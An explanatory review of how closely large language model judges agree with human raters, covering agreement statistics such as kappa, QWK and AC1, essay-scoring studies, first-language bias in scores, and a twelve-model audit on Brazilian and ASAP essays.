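# How far large language model judges agree with human raters in writing assessment, education and medicine

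## How agreement between an LLM judge and human raters is measured

A large language model (LLM) is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that produces text in reply to written instructions. An LLM judge is an LLM used to score, label or compare texts written by people or other models. Researchers have tried LLM judges on student essays, examination answers, summaries of patient records and medical advice, all of which trained people used to rate by hand. Whether a judge can replace those people depends first on how closely its scores match theirs. Several statistics measure that match, and they can give anything from 0 to 1 on the same set of scores, so readers need to know which statistic a study used before they can interpret its result.

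The statistics used to measure agreement between LLM judges and human raters, and several of the test collections, come from the older field of automated essay scoring. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring*, trace that field to Page's Project Essay Grade of 1966, which used linear regression on surface features such as word count, sentence length and punctuation to predict the score a human would give. Later systems, such as e-rater from the American testing organisation ETS, used many more features of language. Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues (2012), in *Evaluation of e-rater for the GRE Issue and Argument Prompts*, compared e-rater's scores with human ones on essays from the GRE, an admission test for graduate study, and ETS then used e-rater to check the human score. Neural networks such as BERT came next. Developers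 had to train all these systems on essays that people had already scored, whereas an LLM can start from instructions alone. The feature-based systems also often did badly on unfamiliar kinds of writing.

### What a judge receives and returns

The judge receives a prompt that normally contains the writer's task, the text to rate and a rubric (the written rules for scoring). Some prompts also include an example of a good answer or a few texts with the scores that humans gave them. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, reviewed 134 medical studies and found other additions, such as an instruction to reason before scoring or retrieved clinical guidelines for checking facts. The judge returns a number or a label, often with a short justification.

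Scoring one text at a time is the format closest to ordinary marking. In a template from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the judge reasons step by step, then gives a whole-number rating from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. In writing assessment the judge may give one overall score (holistic scoring) or a separate score for each trait, such as grammar or organization (analytic scoring).

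In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two texts and picks the better one or declares a tie. Chatbot developers rely heavily on this format. It is less useful to teachers, because knowing which of two essays is better does not show whether either should pass. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) makes the same point about mathematics marking, where the judge has to award partial credit to a single solution and a missing step can change the score.

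Criterion checking splits grading into yes-or-no questions. In *ClinConsensus*, a medical benchmark by Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), physicians wrote 30 criteria for each case. The judge receives the clinical context, one answer and one criterion, and returns "true" or "false" with a brief reason. It repeats this for every criterion, and the answer's score is the number of criteria met. Readers can then see which criteria the judge and physician disagreed on, which a single overall score such as 6 out of 10 would not show.

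### Exact agreement, kappa and correlation

The simplest statistic is exact agreement, the share of items to which the judge and the human give the same score or label. It counts a one-point difference the same as a four-point difference, and it does not correct for agreement by chance. Two raters who choose between two labels at random, using each label half of the time, will agree on about 50% of items.

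Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, subtracts the luck:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed exact agreement. Pₑ is the agreement expected if each rater assigned labels in their usual proportions but without reading the texts. One calculates it by multiplying the two raters' shares for each label and adding up the products. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and negative values are possible.

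Correcting for chance can lower the agreement figure considerably. *Rating Roulette* (2025) reports that people who compared pairs of chatbot answers on the MT-Bench test set agreed with each other 82.7% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic related to kappa that works with any number of raters, was only 0.478 for the same data. The treatment of ties also affects the figure. *MindTailor* (2026) uses as its reference the human–human agreement that Zheng and others reported in 2023, which was about 0.63 with ties counted as a label and 0.81 without them.

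Kappa in this form still counts every miss alike. Essay scores have an order, and a 2 in place of a 5 is a worse mistake than a 4 in place of a 5. Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) therefore counts each disagreement by the square of its size:

QWK = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ), where wᵢⱼ = (i − j)² / (n − 1)²

Oᵢⱼ is the share of essays to which the human gives score i and the judge score j, Eᵢⱼ is the share expected by chance, and n is the number of points on the scale. The term (n − 1)² cancels out, so the statistic is 1 minus the ratio of the average squared gap between the judge's and the human's scores to the average squared gap that would result from shuffling the judge's scores among the essays at random.

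Pearson's correlation (r) measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line, whatever the line's slope or height. Spearman's correlation does the same with ranks in place of scores.

These measures can differ widely on the same set of scores. Suppose humans give ten essays the scores 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 5 and 5, and a judge gives every essay exactly one point less. The correlation is a perfect 1 because the judge's scores keep the order and spacing of the human scores. Exact agreement is 0. Cohen's kappa is about −0.27, below the 0 expected by chance, because randomly shuffling the judge's scores would produce some matches on average. QWK compares the squared gap between the human and judge scores, which is 1 on every essay, with the average squared gap under random shuffling, which is 3.1. QWK is therefore 1 − 1/3.1, or about 0.68.

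Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, uses an approximation that shows where the lost 0.32 went:

QWK ≈ r × 2σ₁σ₂ / (σ₁² + σ₂² + (μ₁ − μ₂)²)

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the average scores of the judge and the humans, and σ₁ and σ₂ are their standard deviations. The fraction equals 1 only when both the averages and the spreads match. In the example, the spreads match and the averages differ by one point, and that difference accounts for the whole drop in QWK. The same one-point gap lowers QWK more when the essays' scores vary less. If the humans had given five 3s and five 4s, and the judge had still scored every essay one point lower, QWK would be only 0.33.

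A steady tendency to score low, which assessment researchers call severity, lowers QWK but doesn't affect the correlation. It is easy to correct by adding a point to each score. A high correlation with a low QWK therefore suggests that the judge needs recalibrating, whereas a low correlation means that it disagrees with the human raters about which essays are better, which no fixed adjustment can correct. The correlation may be enough if the scores serve only to rank candidates, but not if there is a pass mark. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) applied both kinds of test to 54 LLMs that graded answers against a reference answer. Of these, 36 reached a correlation of 0.80 with the average human score, and only 27 of those 36 also passed a test based on kappa.

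Medical studies often report the intraclass correlation (ICC) instead. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the texts rather than from rater differences or random error. The consistency version ignores steady differences between raters and gives the judge in the example a 1, while the absolute-agreement version counts them as error and gives about 0.70. Studies do not always state which version they use. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), which has different LLMs apply one fixed rubric to examination answers, uses the absolute-agreement version, the natural choice where points carry official value. Researchers can also compute an ICC for a single rater or for the average of several raters, and the ICC for the average is normally higher.

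### When almost every verdict is the same

Criterion checking raises a further problem, because one verdict often dominates. Suppose humans mark 90 of 100 criteria as "met" and a judge marks all 100 as "met". Raw agreement is 90%, but the agreement expected by chance is also 90% (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0), so kappa is 0.

Macro-F1 exposes the same judge by another route. For each verdict one computes an F1 score, which combines precision (how many of the judge's "met" verdicts were right) with recall (how many of the criteria that humans marked "met" the judge found):

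F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For "met", precision is 0.90 and recall is 1, so F1 is about 0.95. For "not met", the judge found none of the ten cases, so F1 is 0. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two, about 0.47, so the rare verdict counts as much as the common one. Unlike kappa, macro-F1 does not correct for chance agreement. A judge that decides by coin toss scores around 0.5 when the criteria are evenly split between the two verdicts, so the baseline for chance there is 0.5 rather than 0.

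Kappa can be low even when raters almost always agree, because chance agreement is very high when nearly all the labels are the same. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026), three experts labelled 200 model outputs. On one question they agreed 99.0% of the time, but their average kappa was only 0.17 because 99.3% of the labels were the same. In *Evaluating Quadratic Weighted Kappa as the Standard Performance Metric*, Doewes, Kurdhi and Saxena construct an essay-scoring example in which two raters agree on more than 99% of 1,000 scores, but QWK is only 0.488 because nearly every score is a 9.

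Gwet's AC1 is a common alternative to kappa when most verdicts share one label. It keeps the form of kappa but estimates chance agreement, for two labels, as 2π(1 − π), where π is the share of "met" verdicts averaged over the two raters. As one label approaches 100% of verdicts, this estimate falls towards 0, while kappa's estimate rises towards 1. For *LiveMedBench*, Yan, Ji and colleagues (2026) asked two physicians whether each of 292 machine-written grading criteria was accurate and relevant. One physician approved 96% of them and the other 91%. AC1 was 0.89, but Cohen's kappa for the same verdicts comes to about 0.22.

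AC1 is not necessarily more trustworthy than kappa, because the judge that marks every item "met" also gets an AC1 of about 0.89. On lopsided data, a high AC1 shows that two raters seldom differ, but not that either can recognise the rare case. In medicine, that case may be a missing warning about a dangerous drug. Where one label dominates, the most informative result a study can report is the full table comparing the judge's verdicts with the human raters', or failing that, the F1 score for the rarer verdict.

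### Human–human agreement as the yardstick

What counts as a good value for any of these statistics depends on how well human raters agree with each other on the same task. The human reference, the score or label against which researchers compare the judge, comes from people who tire, misread and hold different standards. If two trained raters reach a kappa of 0.5 with each other, a judge at 0.5 is doing about as well as a person could, but the same value would be poor if the raters reached 0.9.

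The human agreement that a judge is compared with can vary even within one study. Zheng and colleagues had two groups of physicians check the same answers from 11 LLMs against the same criteria, with each group making 82,500 decisions. Macro-F1 between the groups ranged from 0.706 to 0.837, depending on which model had written the answers. The groups disagreed most on answers that were broadly plausible but left something implicit, such as when to seek emergency care. A judge with a macro-F1 of 0.75 would score higher than the physician groups did with each other on some models' answers and lower on others.

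Many studies measure human–human agreement between two individual raters but compare the judge with the average of several. This is not quite fair, because individual raters' errors partly cancel out in an average. The average is therefore closer to the score the essay deserves, and any competent judge will agree with it better than with one person's noisy score.

Uto models this for essay scoring by treating each human score as the essay's true score (the average that a large pool of raters would give) plus a random error. If half of the variance in each rater's scores is error, two raters' scores will correlate at 0.50. Averaging their scores halves the error variance, so two thirds of the variance in the average comes from the true scores. A judge as error-prone as one human will then correlate with the average at √(0.50 × 0.67), or 0.58, and a judge that always gave the true score would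 reach √0.67, or 0.82. If the judge's scores match the human scores in average and spread, QWK will be about the same as the correlation.

These figures are close to those for ELLIPSE, a public collection of essays by learners of English in which each essay was scored by two raters whom the organisers drew from a pool of 26. Human–human QWK, averaged over six traits, is 0.501. Uto puts the QWK of a judge as good as one human at 0.577 and the ceiling for a perfect judge at 0.816. A judge with a QWK of 0.58 on ELLIPSE would therefore seem to exceed human agreement by 0.08, although it would be no better than one of the raters. On ASAP, the most widely used collection of scored school essays, the raters are more consistent and the three figures are closer together. Human–human QWK is 0.754, the level for a judge as good as one human is 0.805, and the ceiling is 0.926.

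A good judge can correlate more strongly with the mean of several raters than those raters correlate with each other in pairs, even though human agreement is commonly believed to be the limit. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) makes this comparison with three raters, yet calls human agreement the practical ceiling for an automated scorer, on the ground that a judge cannot be expected to agree with raters more than they agree among themselves. Uto's ceilings assume that raters err independently. If raters share a bias, such as a preference for long essays, averaging does not remove it and the true ceiling is lower.

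A fairer design treats the judge as one more rater. Han and colleagues computed kappa between each LLM and each of three human annotators, averaged the three results, and compared that average with the humans' kappa of 0.801 with each other. The LLMs and the humans are then measured against equally noisy scores. This design requires the individual human scores, which many datasets do not include.

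### Verbal labels and the 0.70 guideline

Studies often translate kappa into words. Most follow Landis and Koch, who proposed a scale in 1977, or Altman's variant of 1991.

| Kappa | Landis and Koch | Altman |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | poor | poor |
| 0–0.20 | slight | poor |
| 0.21–0.40 | fair | fair |
| 0.41–0.60 | moderate | moderate |
| 0.61–0.80 | substantial | good |
| 0.81–1.00 | almost perfect | very good |

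The cut-offs are conventions. Researchers apply them to both weighted and unweighted kappa, although the two can differ greatly on the same scores. The judge that scored all ten essays one point low has a QWK of 0.68, which counts as "substantial" agreement even though none of its scores matched the human score.

The best-known threshold in essay scoring is a QWK of at least 0.70 between machine and human scores. It comes from *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring* (Williamson, Xi and Breyer, 2012), which sets out criteria for machine scores that testing programmes use alongside human ones. *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2023) explains the reasoning behind the threshold, which is that at 0.70 roughly half of the variance in scores is attributable to the scoring model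 and the rest to error (0.70 squared is 0.49). Two companion rules receive less attention. Machine–human agreement should fall short of human–human agreement by less than 0.10, and the average machine and human scores should differ by less than 0.15 standard deviations, a limit the severe judge would have failed.

The threshold is also a convention, and passing it does not guarantee that machine scores predict true scores well. Casabianca and colleagues describe a test item that easily met the usual standards, with a QWK of 0.86 and almost no difference between the average human and machine scores. They estimated that the machine scores reduced the squared error in predicting true scores by only 25% compared with giving every student the average score.

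QWK also depends on the scale. Doewes and colleagues give an example in which two raters score three texts. Both give the third text a 3, but one gives the first two texts a 1 and a 2, and the other gives them a 2 and a 1. QWK is 0.50. If both raters give the third text a 4 instead, QWK rises to 0.78, although they disagree exactly as much as before. With real essays from one ASAP task, a simple regression model had a QWK of 0.66 when the researchers trained and tested it on the mean of the two human scores, and 0.74 when they used the sum. The human ratings were the same, but only the second result meets the 0.70 guideline.

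## Essay scoring: a review of 65 studies and the tests that followed

Much of the research on LLM judges concerns essays, and the published results range from no agreement with human raters to almost perfect agreement. Li, Chen and colleagues reviewed 65 studies of this agreement, dating from January 2022 to August 2025. They followed PRISMA 2020, a standard guideline for reporting how a review finds and selects studies. They included unpublished work as well as journal articles, which lowers the risk of leaving out disappointing results.

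Of the 65 studies, 53 used essays in English and only three dealt with elementary pupils. The most common judges were OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-3.5 (2022). The synthesis therefore mainly covers how early chatbots scored English essays by older students.

QWK between judge and human ranged from 0.00 to 0.97, and correlations from 0.05 to 0.91. Li, Chen and colleagues give no pooled average. The first version of their paper placed most values between 0.30 and 0.80, but the May 2026 version omits that summary.

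Results also varied widely within single studies. Lee and others (2024) obtained QWKs from 0.03 to 0.59 with different combinations of model, prompt and essay collection. In a study by Masikisiki and others (2023), correlations with human scores ranged from 0.05 to 0.83 depending on the LLM.

Li, Chen and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 usually agreed with humans better than GPT-3.5 did, and that agreement tended to be higher when the prompt contained a detailed rubric and example essays. Studies of public collections such as ASAP also tended to report higher agreement than studies of small classroom tasks. But the authors draw no firm conclusion about causes, because the studies did not consistently define, report or vary these conditions. The figures are also hard to compare, because some studies report only their best result while others report an average or a full range, and a low value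 may reflect poor human ratings as much as a poor judge.

### Overall scores and trait scores

One of the larger tests since then, *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026), used the same five open-weight models (models that anyone can download) and the same prompts to score nearly 40,000 essays from three collections. ASAP 2.0 contains persuasive essays by American pupils in grades 6 to 10, each with one overall score from 1 to 6. ELLIPSE and DREsS contain essays by learners of English. ELLIPSE has scores for six traits, and DREsS has scores for content, organization and language. Three models were versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, from 2024, and two were OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, from 2025. None of the five received example essays or extra training.

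The best judge was the Llama model with 70 billion parameters, which did better than the version with 405 billion. Its QWK was 0.60 on ASAP 2.0, but only 0.41 on DREsS and 0.32 on ELLIPSE, averaged over the traits. Uto estimates that a judge as good as one human rater would reach about 0.58 on ELLIPSE, well above the model's 0.32.

Kucia and colleagues conclude that LLMs agree with humans better on holistic scores than on analytic ones. They may be right, but their design can't isolate the effect of score type, because the collections also differ in writers, tasks and scales. For example, human scores are more spread out on ASAP 2.0 than on ELLIPSE, which by itself tends to raise QWK. A cleaner test would compare both kinds of score on the same essays.

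Kucia and colleagues compared a prompt containing the full rubric with one that gave only the names of the traits and the scale. For the best model, the full rubric raised QWK on ASAP 2.0 from 0.53 to 0.60 and almost eliminated the model's severity. The short prompt did better on ELLIPSE, at 0.32 against 0.24, and slightly better on DREsS. They suggest that long descriptions of several traits interfere with each other, but they did not test this. The largest Llama model, however, did marginally better on ELLIPSE with the full rubric.

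Much of the disagreement on ELLIPSE came from harsh scoring of surface errors. With the short prompt, the best model scored grammar an average of 1.04 points below the human raters on a scale from 1 to 5, and conventions (such as spelling and punctuation) 1.05 points below. QWK for these two traits was about 0.2. The model scored cohesion only 0.12 points below the raters, and QWK for that trait was 0.57.

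Uto's approximation shows how much of the low grammar QWK is due to the model's severity. The standard deviation of the grammar scores was 0.69 for the humans and 0.54 for the model. With those spreads and a gap of 1.04 points, a QWK of 0.20 implies a correlation of about 0.50, so adding 1.04 points to each of the model's grammar scores would raise QWK to roughly 0.49. The same correction would barely change QWK for content in DREsS, where the average gap was only 0.18 points. QWK there was still 0.39 because the model and the humans disagreed about which essays were better.

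Kucia and colleagues recommend measuring such gaps on a small set of human-scored essays and correcting for them. On ELLIPSE, five essays were usually enough to show that a model was too severe. They would be too few to set the correction, because with the spreads above they would leave the grammar gap uncertain by about half a point in either direction.

### Which essays the judges score too high or too low

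Mathew, Taher and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans*, looked more closely at the essays on which judges and humans disagree. They tested three GPT models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 mini, and three Llama models on two ASAP tasks and part of DREsS. Each model received the task, the rubric and the essay, and had to give a score with an explanation. On the ASAP essays, two human raters reached a QWK of 0.72 with each other, while every model's QWK with human raters was below 0.30. The highest QWK for a model on DREsS was 0.34.

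These figures partly reflect how the models used the scale. On one ASAP task, Llama 3's scores had a correlation of 0.57 with the human scores but a QWK below 0.30, so the model ranked the essays much better than it matched their human scores. Newer models did not consistently agree with humans better than older ones. Adding two scored example essays to the prompt helped for some models and collections, but not all.

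The models tended to score weak essays higher than the human raters did and strong essays lower. Mathew and colleagues read the essays where the two sets of scores differed most to find out why. Many of the weak ones were readable but short, with little support for their claims. Human raters scored these very low, while the models often gave some credit because the essays addressed the question.

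An automatic checker found at least one language error, most often in spelling, in every essay that human raters had given the maximum score. The raters had evidently overlooked these errors or thought them unimportant, but the models often mentioned them in their feedback and gave a lower score. Mathew and colleagues suggest that humans forgive small errors when an essay develops its argument well, but they add that this cannot be tested with existing datasets.

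The findings on essay length fit the same account, at least for school essays. On ASAP 2.0, Kucia and colleagues found a correlation of 0.71 between length and human scores, but only 0.47 between length and their best model's scores. They take this as a sign that length biases the model's scores less than it biases human scores. It could equally mean that the model's scores give too little credit for developing ideas, since pupils who have more to say usually write more. On ELLIPSE, length correlated more strongly with the model's scores (0.33) than with human scores (0.18).

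Some of the narrowing towards the middle would appear with any second rater, human or machine. When one person gives an essay the lowest possible score, that score is partly bad luck, and another person would on average score the essay a little higher. The reverse happens with the highest scores. Mathew and colleagues group the essays by one rater's score, so their results mix this statistical effect with a real tendency to avoid extreme scores. The overall spread of scores is a better check, and it suggests some real narrowing. The best model in the test by Kucia and colleagues had a smaller standard deviation than the human reference on nearly every trait.

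*Comparing English Essay Scoring*, a conference paper from April 2026, reports a similar pattern for 1,244 essays by non-native writers of English. GPT-4o's scores had a correlation of 0.58 with the human raters' scores and differed most from them at the two ends of the scale.

### From learners' emails to university essays

*Automated scoring in the era of artificial intelligence* (Aydın, Kışla and colleagues, 2025), one of the 65 studies in the synthesis, shows how well an LLM can do on a suitable task. It used 590 short texts by adult learners of Turkish, who each had 20 minutes to write an email of at least 125 words complaining about a tour. The May 2024 version of GPT-4o scored the texts from 0 to 10 with a six-part rubric and no examples. Between the model's scores and the human raters' scores, QWK was 0.72 and the correlation was 0.73. The model and the human raters also had almost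 the same average scores (6.2 and 6.1) and standard deviations (2.2 and 2.4).

Even so, 15% of the texts received scores more than 2.5 points apart. Where the gaps were largest, GPT-4o tended to give a 0 to texts that did not fit the task, while human raters gave partial credit. It also scored some texts with suspiciously polished passages, which seemed to come from the internet, higher than the humans did.

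Each text received a score from only one of 20 raters, and differences between raters accounted for about a third of the variation in the gap between GPT-4o's score and the human score. The raters' experience, gender and self-described leniency explained little of those differences. A QWK of 0.72 may therefore understate how well GPT-4o would agree with an average of several raters.

*Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Assessment* (Gaggioli, Casaburi and colleagues, 2025), an Italian study, found only chance-level agreement between models and human raters. It used 67 essays from a master's course in psychology, each 2,500 to 3,000 words long and proposing an original project to improve people's well-being. Five models, including GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every essay three times using a rubric that covered coherence, originality,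 feasibility and relevance to the theme. Their QWKs with the human marks were between −0.04 and 0.02.

Correcting for severity could not help here, because the correlations were also about zero. DeepSeek's average mark was within half a point of the human average on a 30-point scale, but its marks did not predict which essays the teachers preferred.

Half of the human marks fell between 25 and 28 out of 30, which left little variation for the models to match. The models' marks were even closer together, with standard deviations below one point. Each model's three runs also disagreed with one another. Gaggioli and colleagues measured this with Kendall's W, a statistic for agreement between rankings. With three runs, W is 0.33 when the rankings are on average unrelated. The highest value for total marks was 0.42, which corresponds to an average rank correlation of about 0.13. Models whose rankings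 vary this much between runs cannot be expected to agree closely with human raters.

Two raters assessed each essay, but nobody recorded who gave which mark, so Gaggioli and colleagues could not calculate how closely the raters agreed with each other. We therefore don't know whether two teachers would have done better than the models. The result is good evidence that these models could not replace the course's markers, but weaker evidence that they could not tell a good psychology essay from a bad one, because the sample contained so few bad ones.

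In *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026) avoided that problem by choosing 50 first-year bioscience essays with a wide range of marks. GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant marked them against seven criteria under four conditions. In the simplest condition, the model received the rubric and the essay. In another, it marked the essays one after the other in the same chat. The other two added human marks as a guide, either alone or with the markers' feedback.

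The models' average marks looked plausible, ranging from 3.6 points below the human average of 66.1 to 7.3 points above it. On individual essays, however, a model's overall mark could be as much as 24 points below the human mark or 21 points above it. A statistical model that Kay and colleagues fitted to the marks predicts that an LLM would give about 66 to an essay with a human mark of 50, and about 67 to one with a human mark of 80. Predictions for a second human marker would also be pulled towards the average, but not this strongly unless human markers hardly agree with each other either. The study cannot rule that out, because each essay had only one human marker.

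Unlike the models in the Italian study, these were fairly consistent when they marked the same essay again. For overall marks, the ICC between repeated runs was 0.97 for GPT-4o and 0.82 for GPT-5.1. However, their marks differed from the human ones. Adding human marks and feedback to the prompt improved agreement only modestly, and not for every criterion.

Results can differ between universities even with the same models and subject. *AI in University Assessment*, a report from the British research project OPRAISE, covers 761 psychology essays from three universities, with marks from routine examinations. The project tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, all much newer than most models in the synthesis. It tried 27 prompts per model on a fifth of the essays, kept each model's best prompt, and combined the three models' marks in a weighted average.

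QWK for the combined marks was 0.61 at Cambridge, 0.42 at Nottingham and 0.33 at Manchester Metropolitan. The models chose the same degree class as the human markers for 63%, 53% and 35% of essays respectively. OPRAISE judged that the Cambridge QWK was close to what two human markers would achieve and that the other two were lower. It lists assessment design, the student body and institutional culture as possible reasons for the differences, but the data cannot separate their effects.

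The three models agreed far better with each other, with a QWK above 0.74 for each pair, than with the markers. They gave higher marks to longer essays and to essays with more varied vocabulary and more complex sentences, features that had almost no relation to the human marks. If the models share these preferences, averaging their marks cannot remove them, which may be why the combination still gave middling marks to the best and worst essays.

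### What separates the high results from the low

A judge can also learn from essays that people have already scored. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026) tested a version of Google's open-weight Gemma 3 that was further trained on 480 essays from TOEFL, an English test for university applicants. The test set was TOEFL11, a public collection of 12,100 essays on eight other topics. ETS, which runs TOEFL, has released only a low, medium or high band for each essay, so Gayed converted the model's scores to the same bands. The model's band matched the human raters' band for 78% of the essays, with a QWK of 0.70.

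| Study | Essays | Judge | QWK with human scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aydın and colleagues | 590 emails by learners of Turkish | GPT-4o | 0.72 |
| Gayed | 12,100 TOEFL essays | Gemma 3 with extra training | 0.70 |
| Kucia and colleagues | ASAP 2.0; DREsS; ELLIPSE | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.60; 0.41; 0.32 |
| OPRAISE | 761 British psychology essays | three models combined | 0.33 to 0.61 |
| Mathew and colleagues | two ASAP tasks; part of DREsS | six GPT and Llama models | below 0.30; at most 0.34 |
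| Gaggioli and colleagues | 67 Italian psychology essays | five models | −0.04 to 0.02 |

Extra training probably explains part of Gayed's result. In 2023, Mizumoto and Eguchi had GPT-3 score the same 12,100 essays without extra training, and QWK was 0.39. Some of the improvement must come from Gayed's newer model rather than the extra training. In 2025, Liu, Lu and Qi reached 0.81 with GPT models trained on 3,192 essays from the same collection, but they tested the models on essays about the same eight topics. Gayed's figure is therefore a better guide to how a trained judge would do on a new topic.

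The Turkish result shows that extra training is not always necessary. The Turkish learners ranged from beginners to advanced, so large differences in quality were easy to see, and their task was short and concrete. The Italian teachers judged whether master's students had proposed something original and feasible, and nearly all the students had done well. I expect most judges, including human ones, to agree less on the Italian task, although no study here has tested the same judge on both.

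Agreement also depends on how a judge uses the scale. GPT-4o happened to match the average and spread of the Turkish raters' scores, so its QWK was almost as high as its correlation. Llama 3 lost much of its agreement on ASAP because its scores did not match the raters' in this way, a problem that training or a simple correction can reduce. A model's age is a less reliable guide to agreement. Models from 2026 did worse at Manchester Metropolitan than a model from 2024 did on the Turkish emails, but the tasks are very different, so the comparison does not show that progress has stopped.

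### Differences by the writer's first language

A judge can agree well with human raters overall and still treat some groups of writers differently. TOEFL11 is useful for studying this because it contains 1,100 essays from speakers of each of 11 languages. Gayed compared essays that human raters had placed in the same band and found that the model gave higher scores to speakers of European languages (German, French, Italian and Spanish) than to speakers of Japanese, Korean and Chinese. On a scale from 0 to 5, the gap was 0.21 points for low-band essays, 0.33 for medium-band essays and 0.30 for high-band essays.

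Such a gap can change the band an essay near a boundary receives. The model gave a higher band to 52% of the European group's essays that human raters had placed in the low band, compared with 34% of the East Asian group's.

The mix of languages in the training essays does not seem to be the cause. Korean and Spanish speakers wrote similar numbers of these essays (56 and 52), yet the model scored Korean speakers below the average for their band and Spanish speakers above it. Gayed considers two other explanations. The model may respond to features of writing that come from the writer's first language but have little to do with quality, or the essays within a band may really differ in quality, since each band covers several half-point scores.

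The published figures give some evidence of real differences in quality. Human raters placed 61% of the German speakers' essays in the high band, but only 17% of the Japanese speakers'. The German speakers' essays in any band therefore probably lie nearer its top, and even an unbiased judge would then score them higher. Ranking all 11 languages by their share of high-band essays gives almost the same order as ranking them by how generously the model scored them (rank correlation about 0.96). Hindi speakers, who are in neither regional group, wrote many high-band essays and received generous scores, while Italian speakers wrote fewer and received average scores. These figures don't rule out bias, because a bias against features of weaker groups' English could produce a similar order. The original half-point human scores would help to settle the question, but they are not public.

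Liu, Qi and Lu had studied four of the same languages in 2025 with a trained version of GPT-3.5. Gayed reports that their model was more lenient than the human raters towards speakers of all four languages, and most lenient towards German speakers.

In *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025) compared how GPT-4o scored native and non-native English speakers. The model scored about 5,600 American school essays from the public collection PERSUADE 2.0 and, in separate sessions, guessed each writer's gender and whether the writer was a native speaker. The QWK between its scores and the human scores was 0.63 overall. When it guessed the language background correctly, its average scoring error was 0.21 points larger for non-native than for native speakers. When it guessed wrongly or was unsure, the difference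 was close to zero and slightly favoured non-native speakers.

This does not prove that GPT-4o marks writers differently because it recognises them as non-native. The guess and the score came from separate sessions, and essays easily recognised as non-native probably contain more of the surface errors on which LLMs and humans disagree anyway. Only about a tenth of the writers were non-native, and two thirds of them wrote on a single topic, distance learning. Differences by gender were close to zero.

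Neither Gayed nor Yang and colleagues compared scores by ethnic group, although PERSUADE 2.0 records the writers' race. The evidence Yang and colleagues cite on race comes from a 2021 study by Litman and others, in which three automated scoring models showed different biases by race, gender and socioeconomic status.

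## Twelve LLM judges scoring the same 2,377 essays

Most essay-scoring studies use their own essays and prompts and test only a few judges, so it is hard to tell whether an unusual result comes from the judge or the task. In an August 2026 audit, Sunkavalli had a panel of judges score the same essays three times each, and looked for faults that assessment researchers look for in human raters: severity, a tendency to let one overall impression influence every trait score, and changes in standards over time.

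Of the essays, 977 are in Portuguese and follow the rules of ENEM, the national examination that most Brazilian universities use for admission. For *Essay-BR*, Marinho, Anchiêta and Moura (2021) collected such essays from two public websites, where experts had graded pupils' work, and converted the marks to the ENEM scale. Each essay has a score from 0 to 200, in steps of 40, for each of five competencies, such as formal Portuguese and the use of arguments, so the total runs from 0 to 1,000. In the real examination at least two reviewers grade every essay, but the collection has only one set of scores per essay. The other 1,400 essays are in English and come from four ASAP tasks, for which two trained raters scored every essay.

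The 12 judges were six Claude models from Anthropic, three Nova models from Amazon, two Llama models from Meta and Alibaba's Qwen3. The newest models are from early 2026, and several generations have followed. Claude Sonnet 4 became unavailable to Sunkavalli partway through, so only 11 judges scored the English essays. All the judges had to answer briefly, with no room to reason before scoring, and judges that reason first might behave differently.

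Sunkavalli worked alone, with substantial help from LLMs in the analysis and writing. The audit was pre-registered, meaning Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and tests before collecting the data, although only the author's own records establish that order. The scores and code are public, and the audit cost about $460 in model fees, so others could repeat it cheaply.

### Similar correlations, very different marks

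On the ENEM essays, the judges' correlations with the human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56, but their average marks differed far more. In this table, a negative gap means the judge was more severe than the human reference. The typical error is the root-mean-square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared gap, which gives extra weight to large misses.

| Judge | Average gap from human score (points out of 1,000) | Correlation | QWK | Typical error (points) |
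|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 183 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 165 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −40 | 0.53 | 0.38 | 165 |
| Qwen3 32B | −55 | 0.49 | 0.24 | 166 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | 0.51 | 0.36 | 170 |
| Nova Pro | −63 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 167 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −101 | 0.51 | 0.32 | 186 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −127 | 0.55 | 0.36 | 204 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −137 | 0.52 | 0.32 | 210 |
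| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 | 0.35 | 216 |
| Nova Lite | −148 | 0.47 | 0.18 | 216 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 243 |

Llama 3.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 correlate about equally well with human raters, but Sonnet's marks for the same essays were on average 219 points lower than Llama's. That is about 44 points on each of the five competencies, more than a full step on the scale. Someone choosing a judge by correlation would pick Claude Opus 4.6, which was the third most severe and had a larger typical error than nine of the others.

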